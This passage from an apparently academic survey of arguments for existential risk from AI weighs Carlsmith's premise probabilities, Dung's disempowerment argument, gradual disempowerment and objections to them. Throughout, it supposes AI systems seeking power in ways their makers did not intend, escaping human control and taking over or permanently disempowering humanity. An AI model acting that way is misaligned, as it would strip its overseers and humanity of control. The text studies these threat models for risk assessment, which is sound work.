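| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building a version that does, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
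| This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treats all these numbers as tentative. When he put low and high figures into the same calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. To guard against the bias Yudkowsky warned about, he also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six.

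The table also shows that faster AI progress could by itself raise the estimate to about 10% at most, which is the product if the first two premises are certain. A much higher estimate requires being more pessimistic than Carlsmith was in 2021 about the goals of such systems or about people's ability to stop them.

He illustrates the incentives with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists engineer chimps that are much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps can design vaccines and plan election campaigns. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it brought them more food. Even people who knew this might find the chimps too useful to leave in the laboratory, especially if their rivals were already using them. The chimps gain influence because people keep giving it to them, and they don't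 have to become any cleverer.

Loss of control is mainly covered by the fourth and fifth premises in the table. The fourth requires a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the disempowerment of everyone required by the fifth. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40% because he expects people to react to serious failures with recalls, regulation and perhaps bans. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. An explosion would leave less time for such reactions, so a reader who expects one should probably raise the 40%.

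### A bolder version from Dung

Dung has defended a similar argument with a much stronger conclusion, that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100:

- By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity.
- If they can build it, they will.
- If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
- If some of it is misaligned, some of that AI will try to disempower humanity.
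- If it tries, it will succeed.

The argument is valid. Dung also invites readers to assign a probability to each premise, which turns the conclusion into a lower bound on the risk. The last premise is almost true by definition, because he calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The question of whether people could resist therefore falls under the first premise. An AI with a 30% chance of disempowering humanity if it tried would not count as capable, although it would still be dangerous.

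Dung supports the first premise without relying on an explosion. He thinks humans control the fate of other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities, and that an AI could be similarly superior to humans in enough of the areas that matter. It would also work without rest, and the computers used to train it could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. But Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. Intelligence seems to bring control only when combined with other things, such as technology and large-scale cooperation. AI would have a head start on both, since it could use human technology and its copies might cooperate very well.

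Dung's third premise is more plausible if there are many developers, because only one of them has to make a mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such system would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But having more developers also makes it harder for a misaligned system to overpower everybody else. In this example, it would probably face nine others of similar ability whose developers had not made the mistake. A very fast explosion would make those systems less of an obstacle, because the leader might finish before the others were ready.

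### Losing control without a takeover

In some scenarios, AI causes an existential catastrophe without any system taking over. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "decisive" if it is abrupt, like a takeover by a superintelligence. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs weaken institutions and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The harms come from many separate systems, which need not share a goal.

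*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of human control, with no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt by AI to gain power. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers, who get most of their money from working, account for about 70% of spending.

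If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will tend to lose out to companies that don't. Workers no longer receive most of the money, so consumers have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. Even the worst governments in history depended on people, who could eventually stop cooperating, but a government that relied on AI might not have this weakness.

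Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps rich, but almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. Either outcome, if permanent, would be an existential catastrophe on the definition used here.

One reply is that pensioners already live well without working, because the law protects their savings. But they also vote and live in countries that still need workers. We don't know how well the same laws would protect people if nobody's work were needed.

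Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so societies slide towards disaster with hardly any effective opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off mass movements, bans or conflict well before such AI exists.

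This is a good reason to give the gradual scenarios a lower probability, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that the political and cultural means of resisting would be weakening at the same time. Conflict could also make these scenarios more likely, because a government that feared a rival's AI might hand more of its decisions to machines.

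*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the whole process of gradual disempowerment might take only a handful of years. Resistance takes time, so an explosion would make this route more dangerous as well, though the route doesn't depend on one.

The gradual route is a separate argument for the same conclusion. It doesn't require the goal premise, since every AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked. It also uses "out of human control" differently. In the four-premise argument, the phrase means that people can't stop a particular AI, whereas in gradual disempowerment it means that they can't change where society as a whole is going, even if they can switch off any one system. Training AI to have good goals would do much less to prevent this second kind of loss of control.

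### Three hurdles for an argument without an explosion

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without an explosion, but thinks that they face three difficulties that the original argument avoids.

One is dominance, because it is harder to see how one system could come to rule all the others if powerful AI arrives slowly and gives rivals time to catch up and people time to learn. As of December 2026, no AI system is close to ruling the others. Several companies have strong models, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show that the company's lead over its rivals is growing.

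Carlsmith argues that no single ruler is necessary. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no one person or government rules it. If most of the strongest AI systems were seeking power in ways their makers didn't intend, and those systems also produced most new technology and wealth, people could lose their influence even while the AIs competed with one another. This is a convincing reply to the claim that the argument needs a single ruler, or "singleton". But Carlsmith's version requires many systems to go wrong, whereas the original argument required only one, so his depends more on the claim that good goals are hard to instil.

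Another difficulty is whether the AI would have enough power. Bostrom's superintelligence has "cognitive superpowers", while Carlsmith relies on more ordinary assets such as money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad asks how these would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He notes a growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing one.

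The comparison is less decisive for disempowerment than for extinction, because an AI that had gained power could keep using it to prevent people from recovering, which bombs can't do. Still, Thorstad is right that the step needs more argument than it has received. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) considers what would have to be true for humanity to lose power as a result of AI gaining it. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

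Progress up to late 2026 only partly resolves this difficulty. Carlsmith's first premise looks much more plausible than it did in 2021, now that agents do so much software and research work. But as Carlsmith says, an AI could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best organisations with the best technology. Nobody has shown how large a lead an AI would need to defeat governments and companies that had capable AI of their own.

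The remaining difficulty is urgency. If the danger is many decades away, today's safety research may be useless by then, just as precautions designed for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be of little use with today's neural networks. Later generations might also be richer and better informed. Recent progress is the strongest answer to this objection. If AI kept improving at twice its old pace, without accelerating further, systems that had seemed sixty years away would be thirty years away. The evidence on training also comes from the kind of AI that developers are now using to build its successors. Urgency affects what people should do now, but the argument can be sound without it, because a risk that is a century away is still an existential risk.

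### What Müller and Cannon concede

Müller and Cannon reject the argument, but they say the main issue "we actually face" is the damage that highly capable instrumental AI could do if people designed or used it badly. They think this might even be a catastrophic risk, and that the problem of control would then take "a very different shape".

They accept that a purely instrumental AI could have more or less any goal, and they now concede that it could be very dangerous. A badly designed AI may well have goals that nobody intended. The four premises don't require the dangerous AI to be superintelligent.

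Müller and Cannon do not concede that the danger is existential. A catastrophe can kill millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover, as it has from wars and plagues. Their warning differs from the argument's conclusion roughly as Carlsmith's fourth premise, about enormous damage, differs from his fifth, about permanent disempowerment. Müller and Cannon think an AI general enough to disempower humanity permanently would also reflect on its goals. If such reflection doesn't reliably improve those goals, they need another reason to think the damage would be limited. Thorstad's doubts about power are a better reason, because they apply to an AI whatever its capacity for reflection.

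Müller and Cannon's phrase "used badly" covers a different case, in which people use an obedient AI to do harm. That could also be catastrophic, but it would not be evidence for the control premise.

### How much would ruling out an explosion change?

The earlier illustration gave the four premises probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose now that there is a one-in-three chance of an explosion, and that it would make capable AI three times as likely and loss of control twice as likely. The figures below are just as invented as the earlier ones, and they average out to them:

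| | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AI able to overpower humanity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| It is out of human control | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| It has dangerous goals | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It destroys or permanently disempowers humanity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.09 | 0.015 |

Weighting the two columns by one third and two thirds gives 0.03 + 0.01, the earlier total of 0.04. In this example, an explosion is not sufficient for catastrophe, because humanity avoids this kind of disaster in 91% of cases where one occurs. It isn't necessary either, because some risk remains without it. But three-quarters of the total risk comes from the first column, where an explosion occurs. Someone who became certain there would be no explosion should lower their estimate from 4% to 1.5%.

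The true difference between the columns could be larger. An explosion would leave developers less time to find and correct bad goals. It would also make near-absolute power more attainable, and Tarsney's results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggest that agents are most predictably drawn to power when near-absolute power is within reach. If the last figure in the first column were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the column's product would rise from 0.09 to 0.144. Gradual disempowerment would add to both columns, since it requires neither an explosion nor an AI that wants to take over.

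Defenders who drop the explosion from the argument need other support for the figures in the second column. Steady progress and commercial pressure are good reasons to expect very capable AI, and competition between developers is a reason to expect some of them to be careless. The weakest point is still the claim that an AI with only a modest lead could overpower everyone else, and evidence that AI is getting better at software doesn't settle that.
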